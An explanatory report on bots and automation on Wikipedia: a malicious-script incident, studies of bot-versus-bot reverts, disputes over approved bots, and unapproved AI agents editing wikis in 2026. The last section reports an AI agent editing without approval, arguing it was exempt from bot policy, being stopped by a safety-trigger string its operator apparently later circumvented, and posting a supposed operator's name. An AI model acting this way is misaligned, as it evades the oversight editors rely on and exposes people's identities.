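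The repair was possible because the script did only what MediaWiki allows users to do. It couldn't reach the database directly, so its edits and deletions were recorded as usual and people could reverse them. The Signpost points out that luck also helped, because the script tried to load code from an outside website whose address no longer existed. Had the address still worked, it could have supplied code to steal personal information, which can't be undone through a page history.

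Some editors complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that the Foundation had turned off scripts everywhere when only Meta-Wiki was affected. Another participant replied that an infected steward's account could have put malicious code on every wiki. The editors answered, correctly, that this script didn't do that, but engineers could hardly rely on that while it was still spreading and a staff member had just run thousands of other scripts. The case for a complete shutdown weakened as engineers learned what the code did.

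### What a revert doesn't undo

A revert corrects the page but not existing copies of it. The bot policy requires people who need large parts of Wikipedia to download a copy of the database, and a copy made between a bad edit and its revert will present the error as the current text. Other websites also reuse articles. Some articles on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, have a footer crediting Wikipedia. Cornell researchers cited by The Signpost found that these articles were very similar to the originals, with an average similarity score of 0.90, where 1 means identical. If such an article copied the bridge's wrong date, a correction on Wikipedia wouldn't change the copy.

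The malicious script itself was hard to withdraw. One participant on Phabricator noticed that the Internet Archive seemed to have a copy, and another posted the code on a public text-sharing site for others to examine.

Reverting a bot's edit also doesn't undo the notifications it triggered. If a bot leaves a mistaken warning on somebody's discussion page, an editor can remove the warning, but the person has probably seen the alert and may have read the message. A newcomer who leaves because of it may not come back to see the correction. The operator can apologize, but that means sending another message to everyone affected.

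An edit can also set off other actions. Suppose a faulty bot turns an article into a redirect to the wrong page. A second bot that repairs double redirects may then change all the article's redirects to lead straight to the wrong page. Reverting the first bot's edit restores the article, but the redirects still lead to the wrong page until somebody finds and corrects them.

User scripts pose a similar problem, because reverting a script doesn't undo what it has already done in someone's browser. After the March incident, one participant on Phabricator worried that one of the many scripts might have installed a "service worker", a program that a browser can keep running in the background for a website. Another replied that a service worker could survive for at most 24 hours after its own script was deleted, and considered the danger extremely unlikely in this case. The first participant also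 wanted the Foundation to unhide the revisions that listed the scripts. Hiding a revision keeps harmful text from the public, which an ordinary revert can't do, but here it also made checking what had run harder for outsiders.

Reverting an article may not restore its earlier appearance. Many articles include templates, which are separate pages with their own histories, and MediaWiki always uses the current version of each. The Signpost gives the example of a box listing California's power stations, which draws on 21 other templates. If a bot breaks one of them, articles that use the box may display incorrectly even though their own histories show no new edit. Restoring an older version of an article won't fix this. An editor has to search the templates for the one that changed, but reverting that template can repair every affected article.

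Undoing bad edits doesn't recover the time people spend on the clean-up or the work they couldn't do in the meantime. At the average rate for 2025, people and bots make about 118,000 edits across Wikimedia's projects in two hours. Many of the edits that the March closure prevented were probably made later, but some people may not have tried again.

Afterwards, as a precaution, the Foundation restricted which outside websites user scripts could contact. An editor reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026) that this had stopped at least two popular scripts for a music project from working. Users could ask for more sites to be allowed, but according to the reply, the Foundation might not be able to support them all.

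## Do approved bots fight each other?

Bots sometimes revert other bots without anyone asking them to. One 2017 study of these reverts found lasting conflict between uncoordinated bots, while another published that year found mostly routine maintenance.

### The evidence for conflict

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined thirteen language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years, 2001 to 2010. They counted an edit as a revert if it restored the exact text of an earlier version of the article. They found reverts by calculating a hash for each revision, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and looking for repeats.

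They started with 6,627 accounts that had some form of "bot" in the name or were listed as active bots. After checking the user pages, they kept the 1,549 bots whose operators they could identify. They treated bots with the same operator as one, and ignored cases where a bot reverted itself or its operator.

On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the period, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. Bots averaged 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. These averages are a poor measure of how prone bots are to conflict, because bots edit so much more than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The difference between Portuguese and German bots also disappeared when the researchers accounted for the number of edits.

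Their argument therefore depends more on how each pair of editors interacted over time. They kept a running score for each pair, adding one when the first editor reverted the second and subtracting one when the second reverted the first. The score kept moving away from zero if one editor did all the reverting, and stayed near zero if they took turns.

Bots took turns reverting each other more often than people did. An earlier version of the paper, *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), reports that among pairs with more than five reverts on English Wikipedia, 52% of bot pairs had a somewhat or well balanced record, compared with 42% of human pairs. On Czech Wikipedia the figures were 77% and 30%. Two bots could also keep reverting each other for years.

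Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meaning bots can end up continuously disagreeing, probably because their operators work separately and have no formal way to coordinate. In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview about the study, Floridi concluded that even good mechanisms don't ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. English Wikipedia had a bot policy and an approvals group for most of this period, so the study's conclusion, if it is right, is a serious criticism of the approval process.

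The researchers believed that the conflict they had observed no longer occurred. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and Wikidata had taken over those links in 2013.

### About one revert per article

According to a press account on Columbia Engineering's website, one of the "most intense battles" in the study was between Xqbot and Darknessbot, over 3,629 articles from 2009 to 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits, and Darknessbot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's.

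That comes to about 3,700 reverts on 3,629 articles, or roughly one per article. Two bots fighting over an article would revert each other on it repeatedly. The running score doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines a pair's reverts across all the articles they edit. If Xqbot reverts Darknessbot on an article about a football club, and Darknessbot later reverts Xqbot on one about a district in Taiwan, the score looks like retaliation.

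Geiger and Halfaker investigated what these two bots did on one page. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a longer dash. The hyphenated title became a redirect to the new one. In February 2009, a second editor renamed the article again to put spaces around the dash, so the hyphenated title led to another redirect instead of the article. Less than five hours later, Xqbot fixed this double redirect by pointing the hyphenated title straight to the article.

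Later that year, a third editor removed the spaces, and Darknessbot pointed the old title back to where it had led before Xqbot's edit. The redirect's text was now identical to the earlier version, so the edit appears in the data as Darknessbot reverting Xqbot. Both bots were running the same code, and either could have made both repairs. Darknessbot also updated 24 other redirects to the article within a few minutes, so a single renaming produced 25 apparent reverts between bots.

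### Two bots with incompatible rules

Some bots undo each other's edits. A wiki link can have two parts, the title of the page it leads to and the words that readers see. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote out both parts of each link even when they were the same. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update.

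This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. Readers saw the same link either way, which may be why nobody noticed for over two years. The operators had no fundamental disagreement, and the problem was fixed after somebody raised it on a discussion page.

The two cases look much the same in the database because in both, one bot changes a page and another restores the earlier text. Timing wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, since FrescoBot often took weeks to undo Mathbot's edits. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out why each bot made its edit.

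### Sorting half a million reverts

Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset to do this on a large scale, because the first study's lacked many details of the edits. It covers seven editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) from 2001 to 2016. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles.

They found that the reverted edits in articles had lasted a median of 62 days before another bot undid them. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot didn't revert the other bot on the same page. Only about 1.5% of the reverts belonged to longer exchanges, with more than two reverts by the same pair on one article.

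They then sorted the reverts by their edit summaries. They looked for wording that bots used for a particular kind of work, wrote a search pattern for it, and checked a random sample of the matching edits against the actual changes. If a pattern caught unrelated work, they narrowed it. They repeated this with the remaining edits until they had more than 60 patterns and few unclassified reverts. The table shows the results for articles in three of the editions, with some of the smaller categories combined.

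| Type of revert | English | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Updating or removing language links | 49.4% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| "Revert" in the summary | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Identified as conflict | 1.4% | under 0.1% | none |
| Not classified | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Bots are also supposed to add and remove notices as part of their other routine work. For example, when an administrator protects a page for a week, one bot may add a notice and another may remove it when the week ends. If administrators often protect the page, these edits can look like a long-running fight.

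Across all seven editions, redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% were real conflict, even counting every unclassified revert and every edit with "revert" in its summary as conflict. For a narrower estimate, they counted only reverts within 180 days by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. Removing routine work left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of the total.

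The lower estimate is probably too low. They identified 1.4% of English reverts as conflict, or about 3,400, which is already 0.6% of the total for all seven editions. Only 1,722 of those passed the test for the narrower estimate. One of the conflicts involved removing notices that a malfunctioning bot had added to many pages. That can take just one revert per page, so a test that requires repeated reverts would miss it. A range of about 0.6% to 4% fits their data better, and it still means that at least 96% of the reverts were not fights.

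### What the second study leaves open

The second study is strong evidence against treating reverts between bots as a measure of conflict, but weaker evidence about how much conflict there was in the years the first study covered. On English Wikipedia, reverts between bots in articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, when bots such as Addbot removed redundant language links. About 41% of the English reverts in the dataset are from 2013. That year added a lot of routine work that wasn't in the first study, which would lower the overall share of conflict.

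(Addbot's own total for March 2013 is higher still, presumably because the two figures count different things.)

The seven editions are all large. The first study also included Hebrew, Hungarian, Arabic, Czech, Romanian and Persian, where back-and-forth reverts between bots were generally more common. Operators there may have coordinated less well, or busy link bots may have edited the same pages more often, but someone would have to read the edits to find out.

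Even within the seven editions, nearly all the conflicts the researchers found were in the English one. They acknowledge that English is their main language and that they probably missed cases in other languages. Around 5% of reverts were unclassified in each of the Portuguese, Spanish and Japanese editions, compared with 1% in the English edition.

Both studies also counted only edits that exactly restored an earlier text. If one bot adds two links and another removes only one, neither study counts the removal. People may also argue over a bot that never reverts anyone. A dispute over whether Mathbot's lists should link to redirects and disambiguation pages (pages that list several meanings of a title) included reverts, but their number doesn't show how large the dispute was. It lasted two months, involved dozens of people and produced about 17,500 words of debate.

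Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict between bots that editors hadn't already noticed and resolved. But they chose some of their cases because they already knew about them, so a conflict that nobody had discussed would have been harder to find.

The two researchers also had long-standing ties to the system they were assessing. Each had volunteered for more than ten years and had helped develop automated tools and bots. Both had been research interns at the Wikimedia Foundation, where Halfaker was a principal research scientist when the paper appeared. He worked on the study as part of that job, though the Foundation didn't fund it directly.

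They disclose all this in the paper. Their experience helped them recognise what a bot was doing, but it may also have made them more likely to see its work as harmless. They published their code, data and samples of the edits so others can check their judgements.

Tsvetkova and Yasseri, who co-wrote the first study, later seemed to accept much of the criticism. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), which they wrote with two colleagues, cites the second study and describes repeated reverts between bots as accidental encounters that rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion. They are usually routine maintenance, or reflect conflicts between the bots' owners.

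But Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, returned to the earlier interpretation. He wrote that pairs of bots had reverted each other for years without people detecting it, and didn't cite the second study. The Mathbot case partly supports this claim, since two bots did undo each other's work unnoticed for over two years, but it doesn't show that this was typical.

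### How to read a log of reversals

Reverts of bots by people are just as easy to misread. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane studied four busy bots on English Wikipedia over three weeks in January 2019. People often reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, but in 93% of these cases they undid a person's edit at the same time. Typically, someone made a poor edit, AnomieBOT tidied up a reference in it, and another editor removed both edits.

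A revert count can also miss problems. Another of the four, RonBot, wrongly added many American footballers to a category for players with no declared position. People reverted some of these edits, and the bot later undid others itself. Newcomb and Mangane counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so most of the bot's own corrections didn't appear in their figures.

The second study gives a rough idea of how much it helps to record the purpose of each change. Of the 561,936 reverts in articles, 30,642 happened within 180 days and were made by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. Someone who knew only the times, pages and account names might reasonably suspect that all of these were fights. The researchers were able to use the edit summaries to set aside about 90% of them as routine.

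The purpose given in a bot's edit summary may still be wrong. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references when it was supposed to add links to archived copies. AnomieBOT restored the deleted parts, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Cyberbot II's summaries still described its edits as rescuing sources.

A log should also record what authorised each change. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove an old redirect from the longer name to the shorter one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again.

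Both bots were doing approved work, so a record of their approvals wouldn't have explained the problem. If each edit had linked to the specific instruction behind it, a reviewer could have seen that Cydebot was following the new decision and RussBot was following an outdated redirect. RussBot's operator, who was watching the bot closely, worked this out and removed the redirect.

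## Which disputes did approval and flags fail to prevent?

Bots can annoy people even when they don't interfere with each other's work. HagermanBot had approval, mostly worked as intended and did a job that editors had long done by hand. But within days of starting in December 2006, it caused an argument that changed how operators build bots.

### A norm enforced on everyone

HagermanBot added names and times to unsigned comments on discussion pages. Wikipedia already had a guideline that everyone should sign their comments, and volunteers such as ZeroOne had been filling in some of the missing signatures, but the bot tried to fill in all of them. According to Geiger, it signed 790 comments on its first day and made slightly over 5,000 edits over the next five days. By the end of the month it had made more edits than any person on the site.

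Some early complaints were about bugs, which the bot's operator, Hagerman, quickly fixed. Others were about what the bot was designed to do. It signed comments immediately, so people who meant to add their names a moment later found a public notice that they hadn't signed. One person called this embarrassing. Others didn't want a program to edit messages on their own discussion pages.

An editor called Sensemaker signed by typing "-Sensemaker" instead of four tildes, which MediaWiki converts into a linked name and the time. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature and added its notice, which Sensemaker usually removed. After about a dozen notices, Sensemaker asked how to make it stop. Hagerman agreed to an exemption within ten minutes and changed the code 15 minutes later. Then another editor, Fyslee, argued that a typed name without a time makes a discussion hard to follow, and Hagerman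 withdrew the exemption. Sensemaker complained in an unsigned comment, and the bot added its notice to that comment too.

The two sides disagreed about who needed to win agreement. Hagerman's supporters thought the community had settled the matter when it adopted the guideline, so anyone who objected should get the guideline changed. His critics had accepted a norm that people enforced now and then, often days later. They thought a program that applied it to every comment within moments was new, so Hagerman had to show that people wanted it. When an editor asked who had given him the right, Hagerman linked to the bot's approval. This was a weak defence because so few people had taken part in the approval.

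Rich Farmbrough, another bot operator, proposed the compromise. He thought Hagerman was right about the guideline but should let people opt out anyway, because the page history showed who had written each comment. He wrote that bots had to be "better behaved than people" to avoid "botophobia". Hagerman agreed the next day, four days after the bot started.

Complaints continued, but Hagerman could now point critics to the opt-out list. Anyone who found the bot annoying or believed it violated editors' rights could join the list, and then had little to complain about personally. Some critics still wanted the bot to sign only for people who had asked for it, but that would have made it almost useless, since people who forget to sign are unlikely to register for a reminder.

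Farmbrough soon made a general version of the opt-out, a template called "nobots". It displays nothing, but bots that support it check for it before editing and skip pages that have it. The template can also allow particular bots by name. It doesn't stop bots whose code lacks the check, so it depended on operators' cooperation and on the Bot Approvals Group. Ramsey, the operator of rambot, made the check a condition when he approved a message-delivery bot called AzaBot that December. AzaBot's operator published the 75 lines of code that performed the check. Other programmers reduced the code to four lines and translated it into five programming languages, and later toolkits for writing bots included the check by default.

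The group never required every bot to offer an opt-out, but it refused some requests for bots without one. Wikipedia's bot policy now encourages opt-outs for bots that deliver notices and newsletters.

Approval was the weak point here because nobody asked the people whose comments the bot would edit. The group checked that the program worked and could rely on a guideline for the rest. A few days' trial on real discussion pages would probably have revealed the objection, which took about that long to appear. Reverting helped little, because Sensemaker could remove a signature each time but the bot would sign the next comment too.

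### Edits too small to be worth checking

Cosmetic edits, which tidy a page's code without changing what readers see, caused a much longer dispute. In January 2017, the Arbitration Committee opened a case about Magioladitis, an administrator. Another editor, Ramaksoud2000, had accused him of refusing to follow the rule against such edits. Administrators had blocked Magioladitis's bot, Yobot, 19 times since March 2009, according to The Signpost's *Concluding 2016 and covering 2017's first two cases* (2017).

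The rule is hard to apply because a bot's cosmetic change is allowed only if the same edit also makes a substantive one. The editing tool AutoWikiBrowser, for example, has a package of common corrections called "general fixes" that a user can turn on together, and only some of them affect what readers see. Suppose a bot with these fixes turned on visits an article to repair a broken web link. It may also remove stray spaces from the code in the same edit. But if someone has already repaired the link and the bot saves the page anyway, removing the spaces is a forbidden cosmetic edit.

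An edit can count as substantive even if readers see no difference. Adding a date to a "citation needed" notice counts because editors track the backlog through hidden categories based on that date. Repairing badly invalid HTML also counts.

Cosmetic edits can take up a lot of reviewers' time. If a bot makes 50,000 of them, and five people see each one in their watchlists and take three seconds each to decide that it doesn't matter, reviewers spend about 208 hours in total. The actual numbers may be very different, but reverting the edits would take about as much time again.

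Magioladitis argued that his edits were beneficial, that the dispute had not affected readers, and that people had accepted the general fixes for six years. The committee seems to have thought that the unclear rules were part of the problem. One arbitrator, Opabinia regalis, later wrote that her first draft of the decision focused on getting the community to define "cosmetic" and included only a mild remedy for Magioladitis. She said that his response to the draft and other editors' subsequent comments led to a stronger remedy.

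As GamerPro64 (2017), in *From March*, reports, the final decision barred him from semi-automated edits that didn't change how a page looked, except to make it more accessible. It also barred him from unblocking his own bot after another administrator had blocked it. Most of the other remedies concerned the system:

- The committee asked editors to go through the general fixes and sort the cosmetic ones from the rest, and to hold a public discussion on the rule itself.
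- It encouraged AutoWikiBrowser's developers to prevent problem edits by technical means.
- It advised the Bot Approvals Group to define each new task clearly enough to "resist scope creep".
- It wanted the people who maintain the lists of fixes to explain new proposals to editors who don't run bots.

The public discussion ran from March to May 2017 and produced a new wording of the rule.

Review and blocking worked in that people noticed Yobot's edits and administrators repeatedly stopped the bot, but each block stopped only the current run. Editors had no quick way to turn a series of blocks into a lasting decision about which of Yobot's edits they wanted, and the loosely defined tasks left a lot of room for disagreement about what the group had approved.

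### An operator who wouldn't answer

BetacommandBot enforced Wikipedia's rules on copyrighted images. The rules allow an image without a free licence only in limited circumstances, and the uploader has to document its source, the provision that permits its use and the article in which it appears. The bot tagged images that seemed to lack this information and notified the people affected. Uploaders generally had about seven days to fix the problem before someone could delete the image.

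The Arbitration Committee considered the bot and its operator, Betacommand, in 2008. He had lost his administrator's rights in an earlier case, partly over his use of automated tools. The arbitrators' draft decision, *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision*, is copied on Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror. In it, they credited him with an extremely significant role in enforcing the image rules across tens of thousands of images and called much of his work commendable, but also proposed several findings against him.

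The bot's operator had used it for several tasks outside its approvals. He had also run the image tagging from the same account as the bot's other work, so people couldn't easily deal with the disputed task without interrupting the others. Nothing required him to use separate accounts.

The most serious finding was that in February 2008 he had the bot post about 50 image notices on the discussion page of a user who had criticised him. The images had nothing to do with that user, and according to the draft he admitted that this was retaliation. No approval process would have caught it, because the bot had permission to send such notices and each of the 50 probably looked like any other.

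Betacommand also let people opt out of the notices, but only if they gave up the right to complain about the bot or the issues it raised, which gave them a new grievance. HagermanBot's opt-out list had calmed people down because it came with no conditions.

The arbitrators acknowledged that he had a reasonable point about opting out, since people who stopped receiving notices might lose their images without warning. One arbitrator also thought it unreasonable to expect individual replies to all the common questions that so much tagging produced, and suggested something like a page of frequently asked questions. That would have helped with the routine questions, but an operator can also tag fewer images, and getting questions faster than anybody can answer them is a good reason to do so.

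The committee's final remedies were mild. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2008), it instructed Betacommand to remain civil, run the bot within policy and avoid further misconduct, and urged him to respond better to good-faith questions. It also asked the community to consider whether the Bot Approvals Group's procedures needed updating. These measures didn't end the trouble for good, and the committee closed a third Betacommand case in February 2012 (Lord Roem and Zhang, 2012, *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*).

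The current bot policy lets operators who can't always reply to questions run a bot only if they make sure somebody else will reply.

The draft also contains an early criticism of the approval process. One arbitrator was uneasy about treating the Bot Approvals Group as a judge of policy, because they understood its role as only checking bots technically. The arbitrator wanted another body to decide whether a task was a good idea.

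### Automation under a person's name

Blocking a bot doesn't stop its operator from making the same edits from an ordinary account. In its first decision on Magioladitis, the committee reminded him not to do this if someone had stopped or blocked Yobot. The reminder didn't cover edits that Yobot was still waiting for permission to make.

According to the Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Case/Magioladitis 2* (2017), editors had agreed that bots could replace ISBN magic links with templates, and by mid-June two bots, Magic links bot and PrimeBOT, had approval for the job. Magioladitis had requested approval for Yobot to do the same, along with general fixes. On 21 June, while that request was open, he began making the edits from his main account with AutoWikiBrowser. The committee wrote that he was apparently using the unapproved bot's code.

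An editor objected 85 minutes later. Because the edits came from an ordinary account, they appeared in the default feed, which hides a flagged bot's marked edits, and this may have helped the editor notice them. Magioladitis stopped on 24 June, after a second editor had complained, and started again on 30 June. He explained that he was working on links that Magic links bot had missed and using the opportunity to make general fixes. He also thought he shouldn't have to stop because a single editor had asked him to, although two had asked.

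By replacing ISBNs, he could also make cosmetic changes that the rules would not have allowed as separate edits. Letting bots combine cosmetic and substantive changes reduces the number of edits, but it also gives someone who cares mainly about cosmetic changes a reason to look for a substantive edit to attach them to, even one that other bots are already making.

In July, the community banned him from using AutoWikiBrowser and similar tools on his main account for two months. The committee then accepted a new case, found that he had ignored the spirit of its reminder, and voted 12 to 0 in September to remove his administrator's rights. It also barred him from making automated edits from his main account and from using AutoWikiBrowser except for his bots' approved tasks. It lifted the AutoWikiBrowser ban in 2020, with a year's probation.

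Magioladitis blamed the case on one opponent, BU Rob13, who had filed it. He said that Rob had been after him and his colleagues since the first decision, and that another very active administrator had already left because of the dispute. He also said that he had begun asking for permission, as the committee wanted. Rob replied that he had only been cleaning up approvals for cosmetic edits, including some that Magioladitis had granted without consensus when he belonged to the Bot Approvals Group. Yobot's request was approved on 22 July, a month after Magioladitis had started making the replacements. This suggests that the replacements themselves were acceptable, and that people objected because he made them before the question was settled and continued when asked to stop.

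The policy on "bot-like editing" covers this kind of case. An editor has to stop making large-scale edits if they go against consensus or contain errors that an attentive person wouldn't make, whether the edits come from a bot, a person with a script or a person typing very fast. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself. The committee added in 2017 that someone who makes many similar edits in a short time should stop and discuss them once other editors raise concerns.

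The committee had tried a different approach in 2012 with Farmbrough, the editor who had proposed HagermanBot's opt-out. It removed his administrator rights and prohibited him from using "any automation whatsoever". Any edit that reasonably appeared automated would count as automated. *R&I review closed, Rich Farmbrough near closure* (Lord Roem, 2012) reports that two arbitrators wanted to ban him from the site entirely. One of them, Kirill Lokshin, argued that the committee couldn't enforce a lesser remedy because Farmbrough had used automation without disclosing it. Another arbitrator called a complete ban "too draconian".

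Farmbrough gave his side in *The Farmbrough amendment request* (Neotarf, 2013). He said the Bot Approvals Group had approved all his bots' tasks, although in 2007 it had been more relaxed about "obviously" good extensions of existing tasks. He had tested tasks thoroughly, in one case checking and saving more than 3,000 edits by hand over six or seven weeks. When people objected to changes in his clean-up work in 2010, he agreed to reverse them and rewrote the whole bot, but the complaints continued. Several readers, including a former arbitrator, called the article one-sided and pointed out that he had repeatedly violated his restrictions.

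In March 2013, an administrator blocked Farmbrough for a year for breaking his ban on automation, less than 13 hours after the complaint. The administrator thought he had probably used some automation, even if only search and replace, which counted because it produces the effect of many keystrokes with a few. Other editors replied that this definition also covered copying and pasting and signing with four tildes, and Farmbrough added the caps lock key.

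The editor Guy Macon tried to work out from the text how Farmbrough had made an edit. The edit was apparently meant to remove the single quotation marks around titles in italics. It removed every opening mark but left the closing mark wherever the quoted word wasn't in italics, so ‘Eureka’ became Eureka’. Macon argued that a person deleting the marks one by one wouldn't leave half of a pair behind, but that two careless batch replacements would. Farmbrough told Neotarf that it was a manual error.

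Macon's argument is convincing, but the rule on bot-like editing would have made it unnecessary. An attentive editor wouldn't make an error like a stray quotation mark, however it got there. But judging edits by their results requires somebody to check them first, and Farmbrough was making a huge number. T. Canens, an arbitrator, defended the total ban because the volume made it impractical to prohibit only the bad edits.

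### More articles than anyone can read

Lsjbot had the opposite problem from Yobot, since its every edit gave readers something new. It created articles in bulk on the Swedish and Cebuano Wikipedias, and Cebuano now has 6.1 million articles, most of them by bots. The benefit is that readers get a short article where there would otherwise be none, and other people can expand it, as they did with some of rambot's articles about towns.

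Having a bot create articles for people to expand later depends on having people to expand them. Reading every Cebuano article once, at a minute each, would take about 102,000 hours, or nearly three years for a hundred volunteers reading an hour a day. If the 66,000 people who edited English Wikipedia in an average month of 2019 divided its 7.2 million articles among themselves, each person could finish at the same pace in less than two hours. The Cebuano edition has relatively few active users, so an error in the bot's source data may stay in thousands of articles because nobody opens them.

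The Cebuano community allowed the bot, so approval didn't formally fail there. But there is too little review, and cleaning up later would also be hard, because it would mean deleting pages along with whatever people have added to them.

English Wikipedia has tightened its limits on mass page creation over time. The approval requirement at first covered only articles, but now extends to other pages meant for readers, including most visible categories, portals and files. The Bot Approvals Group may also require the operator to hold a wide public discussion of the plan. Since a vote in 2022, nearly every mass-created article has had to cite at least one source that plausibly provides significant, independent coverage of its subject. A database entry alone would usually not be enough, so articles like rambot's, which relied on a census table, would probably have difficulty meeting the requirement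 today.

The policy also suggests two more cautious methods, both of which still need approval. An operator can create the articles in small batches, or put them on a volunteer project's pages for people to check and move into the encyclopedia one by one. The second method is slower, but it limits publication to the articles people have time to check.

### Where to set a threshold

PatruBOT, on Spanish Wikipedia, reverted edits based on their ORES scores, which are machine-learning estimates of how likely an edit is to be damaging. The operator of such a bot has to choose the score above which it reverts edits, and a bad choice can do a lot of harm even if the model and the program work properly.

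The table compares the same bot at a strict and a loose threshold on a hypothetical wiki with 10,000 edits a day, 500 of them damaging.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits it catches | 40% | 80% |
| Good edits it reverts | 0.1% | 5% |
| Correct reverts per day | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong reverts per day | about 10 | 475 |
| Share of its reverts that are wrong | about 5% | 54% |

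The loose setting catches 80% of damaging edits and leaves 95% of good edits alone. Because there are 19 good edits for every damaging one, more than half of the edits it reverts are good. An operator who reported only the 80% and 95% figures would be accurate, but could make the setting sound quite safe.

English Wikipedia's bot policy allows anti-vandalism bots to work unsupervised if the community accepts their false positive rate. In this example, that rate is 5% if the mistakes are divided by all good edits and 54% if they are divided by all reverts. People deciding whether to approve such a bot need both figures, and they need the second again whenever the operator changes the threshold. A short trial wouldn't necessarily help, since reviewers may see the bot remove a lot of obvious vandalism and not look closely at its other reverts.

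If people notice the mistakes, they can restore the text quite easily and the operator can raise the threshold, but neither can do much about newcomers who have already left.

### Quantity and consent

In most of these disputes, people would have tolerated a single edit of the kind they objected to. Nobody minded much when ZeroOne signed a few comments, and one cosmetic edit or image notice is hardly worth discussing. People objected when a program or a very fast editor made thousands of these edits. A request for approval mainly establishes that a kind of edit is acceptable and that the program makes it correctly. Dalgali and Crowston found no significant connection between the number of pages a bot would edit and whether the group approved it. That number should probably have mattered more, at least in these cases.

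The people who write the programs also don't have to deal with most of the edits. Halfaker and Geiger observe that people with the skills and free time to build tools have had a large say in which kinds of work Wikipedia's software supports. An editor quoted by Neotarf said that only a small fraction of Farmbrough's automated edits contained errors, but that he made so many edits that the errors took up an enormous amount of the article maintainers' time.

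Arbitration cases are a biased sample, because English Wikipedia has thousands of approved bot tasks and operators who fix a problem when somebody complains rarely come before the committee. Hagerman had about as many angry critics in his first week as anyone, but he settled the main dispute in four days by letting them opt out. The disputes with Magioladitis, Betacommand and Farmbrough went on for years, and in each the committee eventually restricted or warned the operator, over whom the Bot Approvals Group has no authority.

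## What happened when AI agents began to edit wikis?

Magioladitis, Betacommand and Farmbrough quarrelled with other editors for years, but everyone knew who was responsible for their edits. In 2026, volunteers began to find edits by AI agents, systems that use language models to choose and carry out their own steps. Nobody had requested approval for these agents, and volunteers often couldn't tell who was running them.

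One agent wrote articles for English Wikipedia in March. Others posted thousands of messages on a small German wiki from May. The Wikimedia Foundation later found edits on its own wikis that it attributes to OpenAI's agents.

### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent began editing English Wikipedia under the account name TomWikiAssist in the first week of March 2026. The Wikipedian's blog post *TomWikiAssist* describes its edits on AI safety and long-term forecasting, which included several new articles. The agent listed these as "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The Wikipedian found "Long Bets" a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Editors have since replaced it with a redirect.

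Volunteers check every new article on English Wikipedia, and on 6 March they flagged the agent's writing as AI-generated. The editor SecretSpectre noticed the account first, according to the news site ForkLog. When SecretSpectre contacted the agent, it replied that it was an AI. It ran on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and used OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without a person directing each step. The agent then stated on its user page that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its content.

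That notice didn't satisfy Wikipedia's bot policy, which makes a person responsible for a bot's edits. Nobody had requested approval for the agent either, so Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account as an unapproved bot. The Wikipedian and Gizmodo both report that the block came before editors adopted a new guideline on 20 March, so it must have been based on older rules. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* nevertheless connects the block with that guideline.

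An AI agent argued that it should be exempt from the bot policy because it was more than a bot and different from one, as Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier report in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (2026), a news column in The Signpost. This is a poor argument because the agent edited without a person deciding each edit, which is what makes a program a bot.

The argument does point to a real difficulty with approval, though, because the Bot Approvals Group approves one task at a time and the agent didn't have a task in that sense. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). A member of the group once called "tedious repetitive edits" far too vague a description, and the operator's instruction was even vaguer. A trial wouldn't have helped much, since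 50 good edits about forecasting are little evidence of what the agent would write on its next subject.

Before the block, an editor had posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went silent. An editor tried the string again several days later, but it had no effect. One of the editors then found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. Unlike the block, the string depended on the operator's cooperation, as a bot's stop page does.

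Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own discussion pages. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu asked the agent on its discussion page what its purpose was. The agent's long reply included the name of its supposed operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other users' identities, but editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct or, if it was, whom to hold responsible for publishing it.

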